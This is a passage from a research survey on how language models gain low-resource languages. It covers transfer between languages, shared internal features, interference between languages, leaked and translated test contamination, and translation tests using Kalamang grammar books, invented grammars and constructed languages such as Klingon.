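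Similar evidence comes from a larger model and from languages less like English. In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) further trained an English model with 7 billion parameters on translated pairs in ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer and Tamil. It averaged 31.1 BLEU when translating out of English and 38.0 when translating into English. When they replaced the non-English half of each pair with unrelated text in the same languages, the scores dropped to 22.0 and 23.2. Two reasoning tests showed no significant change. A third, on recognising paraphrases, fell from 64.7% to 62.5%.

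That model could translate even without the pairs. It may have learned some of this from translations in the four trillion tokens of its original training data, because the researchers did not remove them. Only experiments that train models from scratch can exclude such translations, and only if their filters catch them. Most of the models in those experiments had between 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and the cleanest removal test covered three European languages that have plenty of text and use the same alphabet as English.

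None of these studies repeated the removal at PaLM's size, so it is unknown how much the 43,046 pairs contributed to its Bengali. PaLM may have been large enough to learn Bengali with few translations or none. But Bengali shares few words or letters with English, so each translated sentence could help a model more than a French one would.

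## How a skill learned in one language works in another

PaLM presumably learned about pizza in New York mostly from English text, yet it answered the question about toppings in Bengali. This is cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses in one language what it learned from text in another. It matters for the origin claim because it lets a model do more with a small amount of text in a language. A model that has learned from English how to answer questions may need only enough Bengali to understand the request and write the reply.

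A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, each layer revises the vectors using the surrounding tokens, and the last layer's output determines the next token. Many researchers now think that the early layers turn text in any language the model has learned into vectors that depend mainly on its meaning, and that the late layers turn the result back into words of a particular language. A skill in the middle layers would then work in every language that the early layers can convert into such vectors and the late layers can produce.

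### Experiments with fake English

The transfer of skills between languages has been a puzzle since mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages without deliberately including translations. After fine-tuning on a task in English, mBERT could often do the same task in other languages. An early explanation was that names, numbers and loanwords link languages because they occur in many of them.

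K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested this with a language that shares no words with any other. Computers store each character as a number, and the researchers added a large constant to the number of every character in English Wikipedia. The resulting Fake-English keeps the grammar, word order and meaning of English but uses entirely different symbols. They trained each model on two languages, fine-tuned it on a task in English or Fake-English, and tested it in the other language. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%.

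| Test language | With English | With fake English | With fake English, words shuffled in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |

Removing every shared word lowered scores by at most 1.4 percentage points. On a second task, finding the names of people and places, only the Russian score fell significantly. Shuffling the words of both languages during pretraining lowered scores much more. When the researchers replaced the second language's sentences with words drawn at random according to their frequency, scores dropped to 34–36%, about the level of guessing.

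Shuffling also makes a language harder to learn, so weaker transfer may not fully explain the lower scores. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, avoided this problem by reversing the word order instead. They trained a miniature BERT on an easy-to-read New Testament and a fake-English copy of it. Their score, from 0 to 1, reflects how often the model's vector for a word or sentence is closest to the vector for its counterpart in the other language. It was 0.70 when the copy kept English word order and 0.01 when the order was reversed, although the model predicted hidden words about equally well in both cases. They found a similar effect with real languages in a larger model trained on English, German and Hindi, where reversing the German text cut the accuracy of transfer to German from 57% to 41% and left Hindi unaffected.

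Dufter and Schütze suggest that models share representations to save parameters, because a small model has too few to handle two languages separately when they work the same way. In their experiment, a much larger model scored 0.58, and the score fell to 0.01 when that model also had separate word-position markers for each language.

The fake New Testament had exactly the same content as the real one, which is never true of two natural corpora. When the researchers gave each language a different half of the text and trained for twice as long, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. Part of the drop may be due to each language having less text, since the model also got worse at predicting words. Still, matching content seems to help even when training does not pair the sentences.

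Fake English is also easier for a model that knows English than any real foreign language, because only the symbols differ. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), a later study that used similar copies, treats transfer between a language and its copy as an upper limit on transfer between real languages that share no vocabulary. Bengali, like Hindi, usually puts the verb last, so a model cannot treat it as English in other letters.

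### Shared features inside larger models

Zhou and colleagues found that separately trained models represented translated sentences in similar patterns, which suggests that the similarity comes partly from language itself. The similarity grew with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. To find out whether one model uses the same internal parts for several languages, researchers have to look inside it and change something.

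Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, did this with two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23, which its developers built for 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks each vector into a small number of "features", many of which match a recognisable concept such as the plural or past tense. For each grammatical concept and language, they trained a simple classifier on vectors from the middle layer and identified the 32 features that most affected its output.

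Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the classifiers' average accuracy for Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. Llama's features were shared across languages about as much as Aya's, so a model does not need training data balanced across languages to develop common features.

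The researchers also changed single features while Llama was translating, and could often turn a present-tense sentence into the past tense or a singular into a plural. The changes had to be unnaturally strong, which sometimes produced nonsense, and some features that strongly affected the classifiers had little effect on what the model wrote. A model may therefore represent a concept in a language without being able to use it in writing.

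Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites activate in all three languages and lead to a feature for largeness, while separate features track the language and select the word. When researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each question. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

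Researchers also compared the features that activate on translations of the same paragraph. Languages shared many features in the model's middle layers but few in the first and last. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large between languages with different scripts, which may help explain why larger models seem to gain languages such as Bengali. The shared features were still more directly connected to English words than to words in other languages. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for a short prompt, so the model may also reach its answers in other ways.

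English is not necessary for this kind of sharing. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages developed features shared across languages, even when no language dominated the mixture.

### Predicting translation from skill in each language

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models translate largely through an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. A model would turn the source sentence into shared features and write the target sentence from them, using much the same machinery that it uses for ordinary text. It would not need to learn each language pair separately, and its translation scores should be predictable from how well it handles each language alone.

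The researchers expressed this prediction as

t(S,T) = β₀ + β_S·l(S) + β_T·l(T),

where t(S,T) is the BLEU score for translation from source language S to target language T. The terms l(S) and l(T) are the model's scores on a test in each language alone, and the β values are constants fitted to the data. A second formula adds a term for the pair, β_ST·l(S)·l(T). If models relied on machinery for particular pairs, the second formula should fit better.

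Brinton and colleagues compared the formulas for Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, both with 8 billion parameters, in 18 languages. The table gives R-squared, the share of the variation in BLEU that each formula accounts for.

| Test in a single language | Llama | Llama, with pair term | Aya | Aya, with pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (Global MMLU) | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
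| Preferring grammatical sentences (MultiBLiMP) | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Predicting text (perplexity) | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Scores on the general-knowledge test predicted translation quality well, with an average error of 2.9 BLEU for Llama and 3.6 for Aya. The pair term added almost nothing, and its effect was never statistically significant. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was nearly useless as a predictor, possibly because tokenizers split some languages into many more pieces than others, which makes perplexity hard to compare across languages.

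The pair term can detect a bonus when a model is good at both languages, but not a special affinity between two particular languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Another analysis in the paper is better at testing for such affinities. It uses the BLEU scores to estimate one value for each language as a source and one as a target. These values explained 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya, so effects specific to a pair can account for at most the remaining 7% or 12%.

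Neither analysis rules out that the models learned from translations. In PaLM's data, the languages with the most text also have the most translations. If the same is true of Llama's data, a high general-knowledge score in a language may partly indicate that the model learned from many translations.

The target language affected the scores much more than the source language did. Average BLEU varied 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages for Llama, and 3.9 times as much for Aya. Writing a language may be harder than understanding it, although BLEU also penalises a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

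#### Tests on attention heads

For causal evidence, the researchers turned to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's vector to another's. They took a correct translation r and calculated its probability twice, once when the prompt contained the sentence it translates and once when it contained an unrelated sentence. The difference,

M = log P(r | right sentence) − log P(r | wrong sentence),

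measures how much the translation depends on the source. They then estimated how M would change if a single head behaved as it did with the wrong sentence. They repeated this for 100 examples in each of the 56 directions between eight languages.

In Llama, the most important heads were in layers 13 and 14, just before the middle of the stack. Some of them ranked among the top 20 in all 56 translation directions. The researchers disabled the ten most helpful heads for each target language by fixing each head's output at its average. BLEU fell in all eight languages. It fell about twice as much as when they disabled ten random heads in the same layers.

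Disabling the helpful heads also made the models worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, again more than disabling random heads did. Llama's preference for grammatical sentences fell by 0.092 on average, compared with 0.069 with random heads, while Aya's fell by less than with random heads. The same heads therefore seem to help with both translation and answering questions, but there is little evidence that they matter more than other heads for grammar.

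#### Learning Xhosa without translations

If translation depends on skill in each language, training a model on ordinary text in a language it handles poorly should improve its translation. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, a language of South Africa. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on unpaired text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German, and another copy on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. They used 100 million tokens for each copy. They replaced Aya 23 with TinyAya, which has 3 billion parameters, because Aya 23 was available only in a version already tuned to follow instructions.

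| Model | Direction | Before | After unpaired text | After translated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya | Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama | English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya | English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

Unpaired text improved Llama's translation into English 99% as much as translated pairs did, and TinyAya's 73% as much. Translation into Xhosa remained very poor with either kind of data, and unpaired text improved Llama's only 38% as much as pairs did. German and Thai, which Llama already translated well, showed no consistent improvement.

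The result is good evidence that a model can become better at translating a language without further translations, but not that it can do so without any translations at all. Llama already scored nearly 17 BLEU from Xhosa before the experiment, and the researchers did not examine its pretraining data. They caution that shared representations may form only if pretraining includes parallel text. Translation scores dropped when researchers trained models without bilingual documents, which supports that caution.

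### Instructions in English, answers in French

Fine-tuning provides another kind of evidence, because developers usually know much more about their fine-tuning data than about their pretraining data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests and compared answers from the model, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on this data, more than 96% of which was in English.

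InstructGPT, which was fine-tuned on English instructions, also followed instructions in other languages. In one example, GPT-3 and InstructGPT received a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, as if continuing a list of writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The fine-tuning had apparently changed how the model treated requests in general.

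The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the effect and did not measure how often it occurred. They noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to an instruction in another language, which is consistent with a shared skill and English as the default output language. GPT-3 could already perform such tasks with more careful prompting, and the small non-English part of the fine-tuning data may have included some French. InstructGPT therefore shows that a behavior learned from almost entirely English examples can transfer to other languages, but not that it can transfer to an unseen language.

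### How much one language helps another

Languages also compete for a model's limited parameters. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both help and interference in 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a model on one language for 42 billion tokens and recorded its loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Then they counted how many tokens a second model needed to reach the same loss when half its text was in another language. If d is 42 billion and b is the second model's total, the transfer score is

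(2d − b) ÷ d.

If the other language neither helps nor harms, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the language being tested, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the others in a table of 38 languages. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. But the average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that do not, so a typical partner slowed learning. Help was often one-sided, and the benefit from language A to language B barely predicted the benefit from B to A.

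The importance of script does not necessarily contradict the fake-English experiments, where different symbols made little difference, because the studies measured different things. In the fake-English experiments, K and colleagues tested whether a model could apply a task to another language after pretraining, while Longpre and colleagues measured how quickly a model learned to predict text, which shared spellings directly help. Languages with a common script also tend to share vocabulary and history, and an average over real languages cannot fully separate these influences.

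The study also treats transfer as extra data. Leaving aside repeated text, its formula for the effective amount of data in a language is

D_eff = D_own + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τ_other·D_other,

where D₁ to D₃ are the amounts of text in three companion languages and each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to one in the language itself. With separate weights for the companion languages, the formula had an R-squared of 0.82 on mixtures that the researchers had not used to fit it. Without them, R-squared was 0.66.

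Text in other languages can matter for learning a low-resource language even if each token helps very little. If a token in another language were worth a thousandth of a Bengali token, the rest of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens would add the equivalent of about 780 million Bengali tokens, nearly four times the higher estimate of how many the data actually contained. The figure of a thousandth is invented, and nobody has published a real one for PaLM, but the example shows why Bengali's share of the data is a poor guide to what the model could learn.

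A model trained on more languages needs to be larger and needs more text overall, but it needs less text in each language. According to Longpre and colleagues' fitted formula, a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep the same loss in each by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total. This is nearly a third less text per language (2.74 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69).

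### Whether many skills could arrive together

Shared representations suggest how a whole set of skills might seem to appear at once. Suppose that a model can solve a problem in Bengali only if it understands the question, and that it then does as well as in English. Its score would be roughly

Bengali score = share of questions understood × English score.

If the model solves 60% of arithmetic problems in English and its understanding of Bengali questions rises from 10% to 80%, its Bengali score rises from 6% to 48%. On a trivia test where it scores 80% in English, its Bengali score rises from 8% to 64%. A tester would see two new skills, and perhaps a dozen with more tests, even though the model had only become better at reading Bengali. The change would look sudden if understanding improved abruptly or if the tester had skipped the models in between.

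The closest real example comes from Basque. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Basque text. Less than 0.005% of the model's original data was Basque. For one copy, 20% of the new data was English. That copy's average accuracy on four Basque tests, covering trivia, language proficiency, exams and reading, jumped by 8 percentage points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, a span of about two billion tokens.

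The copy trained only on Basque never made this jump. It finished at 28.9%, barely above the original model's 27.4%, while the copy with English reached 34.1%. Yet the two copies ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well. They differed in a skill that has little to do with Basque, which is working out a task from examples in the prompt, such as picking the largest of three numbers. In the researchers' tests, the Basque-only copy lost this ability almost completely within the first few training steps and recovered less than half of it. Including English in only the first tenth of the training prevented most of the damage.

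This supports the idea that a model combines knowledge of a new language with skills it already has. Both copies learned Basque, but only one kept the skill that the tests required. The sudden rise is weaker evidence that several skills appear together, because Elhady and colleagues plotted the average of the four tests, and one or two tests could have produced most of the rise. The probabilities assigned to right and wrong answers had also begun to diverge early in training. With the newer Llama 3.1, leaving out English lowered the final Basque score by less than one point.

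Other evidence suggests a more gradual process. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) examined BLOOM, a multilingual model, at several checkpoints. After 6 billion tokens, the model often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages, and these merged as training continued. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that translation also develops after an early phase of frequent copying. In Dufter and Schütze's miniature models, however, sharing between languages rose late, when predictions were hardly improving, so a developer who watched only the loss could miss it.

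A model's internal representations of different languages can become more alike without more transfer between those languages. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) tracked how consistently models answered factual questions across languages. For languages with the same script, consistency reached 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and then hardly changed, even though accuracy kept improving and the representations kept becoming more alike. For languages with different scripts, consistency rose by only 0.04 to 0.07 during training.

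It is therefore plausible, but not established, that many skills become usable in a language at about the same time. None of these studies measured reading and a range of other skills in one low-resource language at successive checkpoints. A study that did would need to divide each score by the English score on the same questions and check whether the ratios rise together. PaLM's arithmetic scores can be compared with English in this way, but there are no matching figures for other skills.

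A model would probably not gain all these skills at the same time, because some require knowing much more of the language than others. It can answer a multiple-choice question by understanding it and choosing a letter, but to summarize or translate, it also has to write in the language. After the Xhosa training, Llama scored 24.81 BLEU translating into English and 2.49 into Xhosa, which suggests that skills that require writing in the language could lag far behind.

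## Leaked test sentences, and tests in languages a model has not seen

A high score in a low-resource language does not prove that a model knows the language, because the test may have been in the training data. This problem, called test contamination, is a particular risk in low-resource languages, which have so few tests that most researchers use the same public ones. FLORES, the translation test that Briakou and colleagues gave PaLM, is online with its reference translations. Researchers can look for signs of a leak, write new tests, or test the model in a language so obscure or so recently invented that the model is very unlikely to have learned it in training.

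### Comparing an old test with a new one

Enis and Hopkins (2024), in *From LLM to NMT*, checked whether test sentences had leaked into the training data of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. They could not search that data, so they built a second translation test from BBC News, which publishes some articles in several languages. They paired articles that used the same pictures, then used a program to match the sentences. They kept only pairs whose English article appeared after September 1, 2023, too late for Claude to have learned from it. The test covered translation between English and 36 other languages, with 100 sentences for each.

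News may be harder to translate than the encyclopedia sentences in FLORES, so a lower score on the BBC sentences would not prove a leak. Enis and Hopkins therefore also ran Google Translate and NLLB-54B, a translation model from Meta, on both tests. If FLORES were just easier, all three programs should benefit about equally. For translation into English, the gap between Google and NLLB was about the same on both tests, but Claude did better relative to both programs on FLORES than on the BBC sentences. Enis and Hopkins concluded that Claude had probably seen FLORES and that its results there were 1 to 2 percentage points too high.

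That distortion is small, but so were the differences between the programs. When translating into English, Claude beat both rivals in 58% of the languages on FLORES but in only 25% on the BBC sentences. Bengali was among that 25%, so a leak does not explain Claude's ability to translate it.

New tests can also have flaws. Google did suspiciously well at translating the BBC sentences out of English, perhaps because BBC journalists start from a Google draft when they translate an article. Enis and Hopkins also used a Maltese test with translations from 2024. Google scored nearly perfectly on translating from Maltese into English, which suggests that the reference translations began as Google translations.

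A leak can inflate scores much more than it apparently inflated Claude's. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, planted test sentences in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When they planted both a sentence and its translation, the larger model's score rose by up to 30 BLEU, and the inflation was 2.5 times as large as in the smaller model. Planting only one of the two had smaller and less consistent effects.

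A leaked test can also make a skill seem to appear only once models are large enough. The largest model may score far higher than the smaller ones because it memorises more.

### Leaks from one language to another

FLORES has the same sentences in every language, so all its tests of translation into English share one set of English answers. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) confirmed that BLOOMZ, a version of the multilingual model BLOOM, had learned from FLORES. It also found that fine-tuning a Llama model on some of the FLORES pairs contaminated other translation directions, because the model had memorised the answers. A test of translation from Bengali into English can therefore be contaminated even if none of its Bengali sentences leaked.

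Replacing the names in the source sentences consistently lowered the BLEU score, which makes it an easy check for memorisation. Rewording the sentences did not reliably stop the model from recalling the memorised answers.

It is unclear how many models have this problem. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects the results of earlier checks and lists FLORES as contaminated in all seven models for which it reports a result, including Llama 3.1. But *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* used a Llama model as its example of an uncontaminated model. The two papers may cover different versions of Llama, or the detection methods may give different results.

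A drop on an altered test does not prove memorisation either. *Cultivar* (2026) adapts the content of FLORES to particular places but keeps the sentence structure. Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X-PPO 7B lost more than 8 BLEU on the altered sentences, while the other models' scores changed by less than 2. Yet these two models were not significantly more likely than the others to write the original FLORES words where the altered sentences called for different ones. They may have adapted too closely to FLORES without memorising its text.

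Multiple-choice tests can also leak through translation. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated three English tests into seven languages, trained models on the translations, and then gave the models the original English tests. One of the tests was MMLU, which has about 14,000 general-knowledge questions with four choices each.

Yao and colleagues also devised a way to detect such leaks. They replaced the wrong choices for each question with correct answers to other questions. The choices for a question about the capital of Peru might then be Lima, photosynthesis, 1789 and habeas corpus. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, but a model that has memorised the answers may do worse because it remembers all four choices as correct. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

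| Language of the leaked test | Score on English MMLU | Score with swapped choices |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 63.8% | 90.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 62.8% |
| French | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 52.7% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 47.1% |
| German | 65.3% | 29.5% |

Checks that look for memorised text missed nearly all of the translated leaks. One such check measures how well a model can reproduce the answer choices word for word. On MMLU, the clean model scored 10% and the model trained on the English test scored 73%, but the models trained on translations of it scored 2% to 5%.

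These were extreme leaks, since the models trained on the leaked test 36 times. A single copy on a web page would have less effect. The swapping test can also mislead. Yao and colleagues tried it on public models and flagged Phi-2 because its MMLU score rose by only 1.2 points with the easier choices. But Phi-2 had scored just 23.8% on the original test, no better than guessing, and a model that had memorised the answers should have scored well on it.

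*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that training on Arabic translations of MMLU raised the English scores of all four models tested, so a different alphabet does not prevent such leaks. For low-resource languages, leaks from English are more likely, because many of their tests are translated from English. Google, for example, tested PaLM on arithmetic problems translated into Bengali. A model that had memorised the English originals might recall the answers when given the Bengali versions. Nothing suggests that PaLM did this, but searching its training data for the Bengali questions would not rule it out.

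### Leaks within very small collections

Researchers who study a very small language often have only one collection of translated sentences. They use one part for training, or as examples in the prompt, and the rest for testing. If the same sentences appear in both parts, test answers leak into the training data or the prompt.

*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) describes an extreme case, a test of translation from Egyptian hieroglyphs into German in which 32% of the reference translations also occurred in the training data. Translation models scored up to 83.8 BLEU on these items but only 30.9 to 39.2 on the clean ones. A program that only retrieved stored text scored 81.8. The clean set has 34 items, so its scores are uncertain by 7 to 14 BLEU, but the gap appeared in all five model configurations. Set phrases are common in ancient texts and in the religious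 texts that make up much of the available writing in many small languages.

*A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (Parshakov, 2026) describes a test designed to avoid this kind of leak. Komi-Yazva is an endangered language from Russia's Perm region, distantly related to Finnish. The test has 457 sentences from 74 stories, each with a Russian translation. Sentences from the same story often share names and phrases, so Parshakov divided the collection by story into five groups. When a model translated a sentence, the examples in its prompt came only from the other four groups. A program chose the examples whose spelling most resembled the test sentence, so anyone can reproduce the prompts exactly.

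Ten models averaged 19.7 chrF without examples, 31.6 with four and 33.0 with eight, so most of the benefit came from the first four. The choice of model mattered even more. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.2 and Qwen3 30B scored 18.6.

Parshakov's method prevents leaks through the prompt but not through pretraining. The stories come from a 1961 book by the linguist V. I. Lytkin, and any of the models could have trained on a scan of it. The models may also have learned from text in Komi-Zyrian, a better-documented relative. The new collection is online too, so later models may have trained on the test itself.

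### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, is almost absent from the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models teaching materials for it in the prompt and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. According to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test, the materials include a grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with English translations. The models' best scores were 44.7 chrF into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

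In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) criticised the test for having only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy. The human learner might also have picked up some Kalamang from the test sentences. More importantly, the test did not show whether the grammar book's explanations of rules had helped, or only the hundreds of translated examples that illustrate them.

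Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that can take the whole book in one prompt. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, so their scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
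| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book, a word list and 400 more translated sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Adding the book's explanations to its examples did not help translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. But when Aycock and colleagues laid out the example sentences more neatly, each with a word-by-word gloss, the examples scored 33.7, which was 0.7 points below the whole book.

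The explanations on their own roughly doubled the scores that Gemini reached with no material. Aycock and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to vocabulary. Scores were higher when more of the test's words appeared in the prompt, and the explanations had no significant effect beyond that. Gemini seems to have used the grammar largely as a dictionary with example sentences.

A much smaller translation model did about as well in one direction. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's translated sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English.

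The results were very different for Nepali, a language Gemini already knew. With no material in the prompt, Gemini scored 42.5 translating into Nepali and 65.2 translating into English. Adding a Nepali grammar changed the scores little, to 42.6 and 64.4. For Guarani, a language of Paraguay, adding a grammar made translation worse in both directions.

### Languages made up for a test

Researchers can be surer that a language is new to a model if they invent it themselves. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, made new languages by enciphering French and Latin. They found that models could learn some grammar from explanations, but learned less as the grammar became more complex.

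In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented both languages in each pair, including all the words. A synchronous grammar is a list of paired rules that builds a sentence in two languages at once. In a grammar for English and Japanese, for example, one rule would put the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, and another would pair "the box" with "hako wo". Applying such rules produces "I open the box" together with "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

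The prompt contained the whole grammar and a sentence to translate, but no example translations. Each sentence had a known correct translation, so Petty and colleagues could score by exact match, which counts a translation as correct only if all of it is correct.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact match | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5 mini, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 99.8 | 97.5% |
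| 837 | 91.2% | 99.2 | 57.5% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 97.0 | 8.3% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 90.9 | 1.3% |

GPT-5 could clearly translate between two languages it had never seen, at least with a small grammar. With 8,037 rules, it got more than half the sentences wrong, though a reader would expect nearly perfect translation from its chrF++ score of 90.9. The figures vary a good deal between grammars. In another of the paper's experiments, with nearly the same settings and 8,026 rules, GPT-5 got only 21% of sentences right.

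Changing the word order between the two languages made almost no difference, but GPT-5 did worse when the target language used Cyrillic letters and worse still when it used Hebrew ones. It never produced a correct sentence in Hebrew script with vowel marks, even with the smallest grammars. The rules were equally simple in each script, so the difficulty must have been in writing unfamiliar strings of characters. A model may therefore learn a new language's grammar and still fail to write the language correctly.

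Unlike Aycock and colleagues, Petty and colleagues conclude that models can use a description of a language without example translations. But the Kalamang grammar that Aycock and colleagues used is written in prose for linguists, while Petty and colleagues used artificial grammars made of precise rules, most of which are vocabulary entries in the larger grammars. GPT-5 is also newer and stronger than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Neither study shows that a model can work out a real language from prose explanations alone. In both studies, vocabulary is a large part of the problem. GPT-5's most common mistakes included choosing the wrong word and leaving a word untranslated.

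Some evidence suggests that models can also follow rules written in ordinary prose. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described made-up languages to several models in plain English, with no example outputs. Some answers matched the translation key exactly, but results varied widely between models. The researchers aimed only to show that models can follow rules this way, not to measure how reliably they do.

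### Esperanto, Klingon and other constructed languages

Other constructed languages are decades old and have enthusiasts who write in them. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected sentences with English translations in 21 of these languages. Esperanto accounts for nearly 21 million pairs, and the other 20 languages have about 430,000 between them. The researchers tested 12 models on translation in both directions. Ten were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

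Sixteen of the languages take their vocabulary from natural languages. The Interlingua translation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the words "Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal", which many readers of English or Spanish can nearly follow. The other five languages have invented vocabularies. In Kotava, the same sentence begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf is miltaf".

Borrowed words helped a great deal. For languages with borrowed vocabulary, the open-weight models averaged 35.2 chrF++ translating into English and 21.3 translating out of it, compared with 14.5 and 9.2 for languages with invented vocabulary. Models translated Volapük much less well than similar languages, which fits this explanation because its creator altered the borrowed words so heavily that they are hard to recognise. A model can therefore understand part of an unfamiliar language if it knows related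 ones, as Vasilescu allowed in the dispute over PaLM.

#### The link with exposure

Models may have seen these languages in training, because the texts come from public websites and collections. Jeong and colleagues estimated exposure to each language by taking up to 10,000 eight-token sequences from its texts and counting how often they occurred in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, which anyone can search. For languages with borrowed vocabulary, exposure correlated with translation scores, at 0.73 in one direction and 0.56 in the other.

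Languages with invented vocabulary showed no such pattern, but five languages are too few to show that exposure doesn't matter. The positive correlation is also hard to interpret, because the test sentences come from the same sources as the sequences used to measure exposure. A model with more exposure may also have seen more of the test sentences.

For each word in a test sentence, the researchers added to the prompt the dictionary entry with the most similar spelling. This improved translation into English by Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, by 9.8 points for languages with invented vocabulary and 5.1 points for the others. This fits the Kalamang result, where the words in the prompt largely determined the score.

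#### What the learning curves show

Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on each of the eight languages with more than 20,000 translated pairs. They saved checkpoints at 1,024 tokens and at each doubling up to 1,048,576, counting only the tokens of the translations the model had to produce. The table gives chrF++ scores before training and at the last of these checkpoints.

| Language | Vocabulary | Out of English | Into English |
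|---|---|---|---|
| Quenya | Invented | 8.6 → 68.3 | 19.6 → 74.2 |
| Klingon | Invented | 7.9 → 56.5 | 9.7 → 55.4 |
| Lojban | Borrowed | 9.0 → 43.5 | 19.0 → 46.3 |
| Toki Pona | Borrowed | 13.3 → 59.6 | 23.2 → 41.1 |
| Lingua Franca Nova | Borrowed | 30.3 → 64.2 | 53.4 → 67.2 |
| Ido | Borrowed | 37.5 → 51.0 | 50.0 → 59.6 |
| Esperanto | Borrowed | 49.5 → 54.3 | 60.5 → 63.0 |
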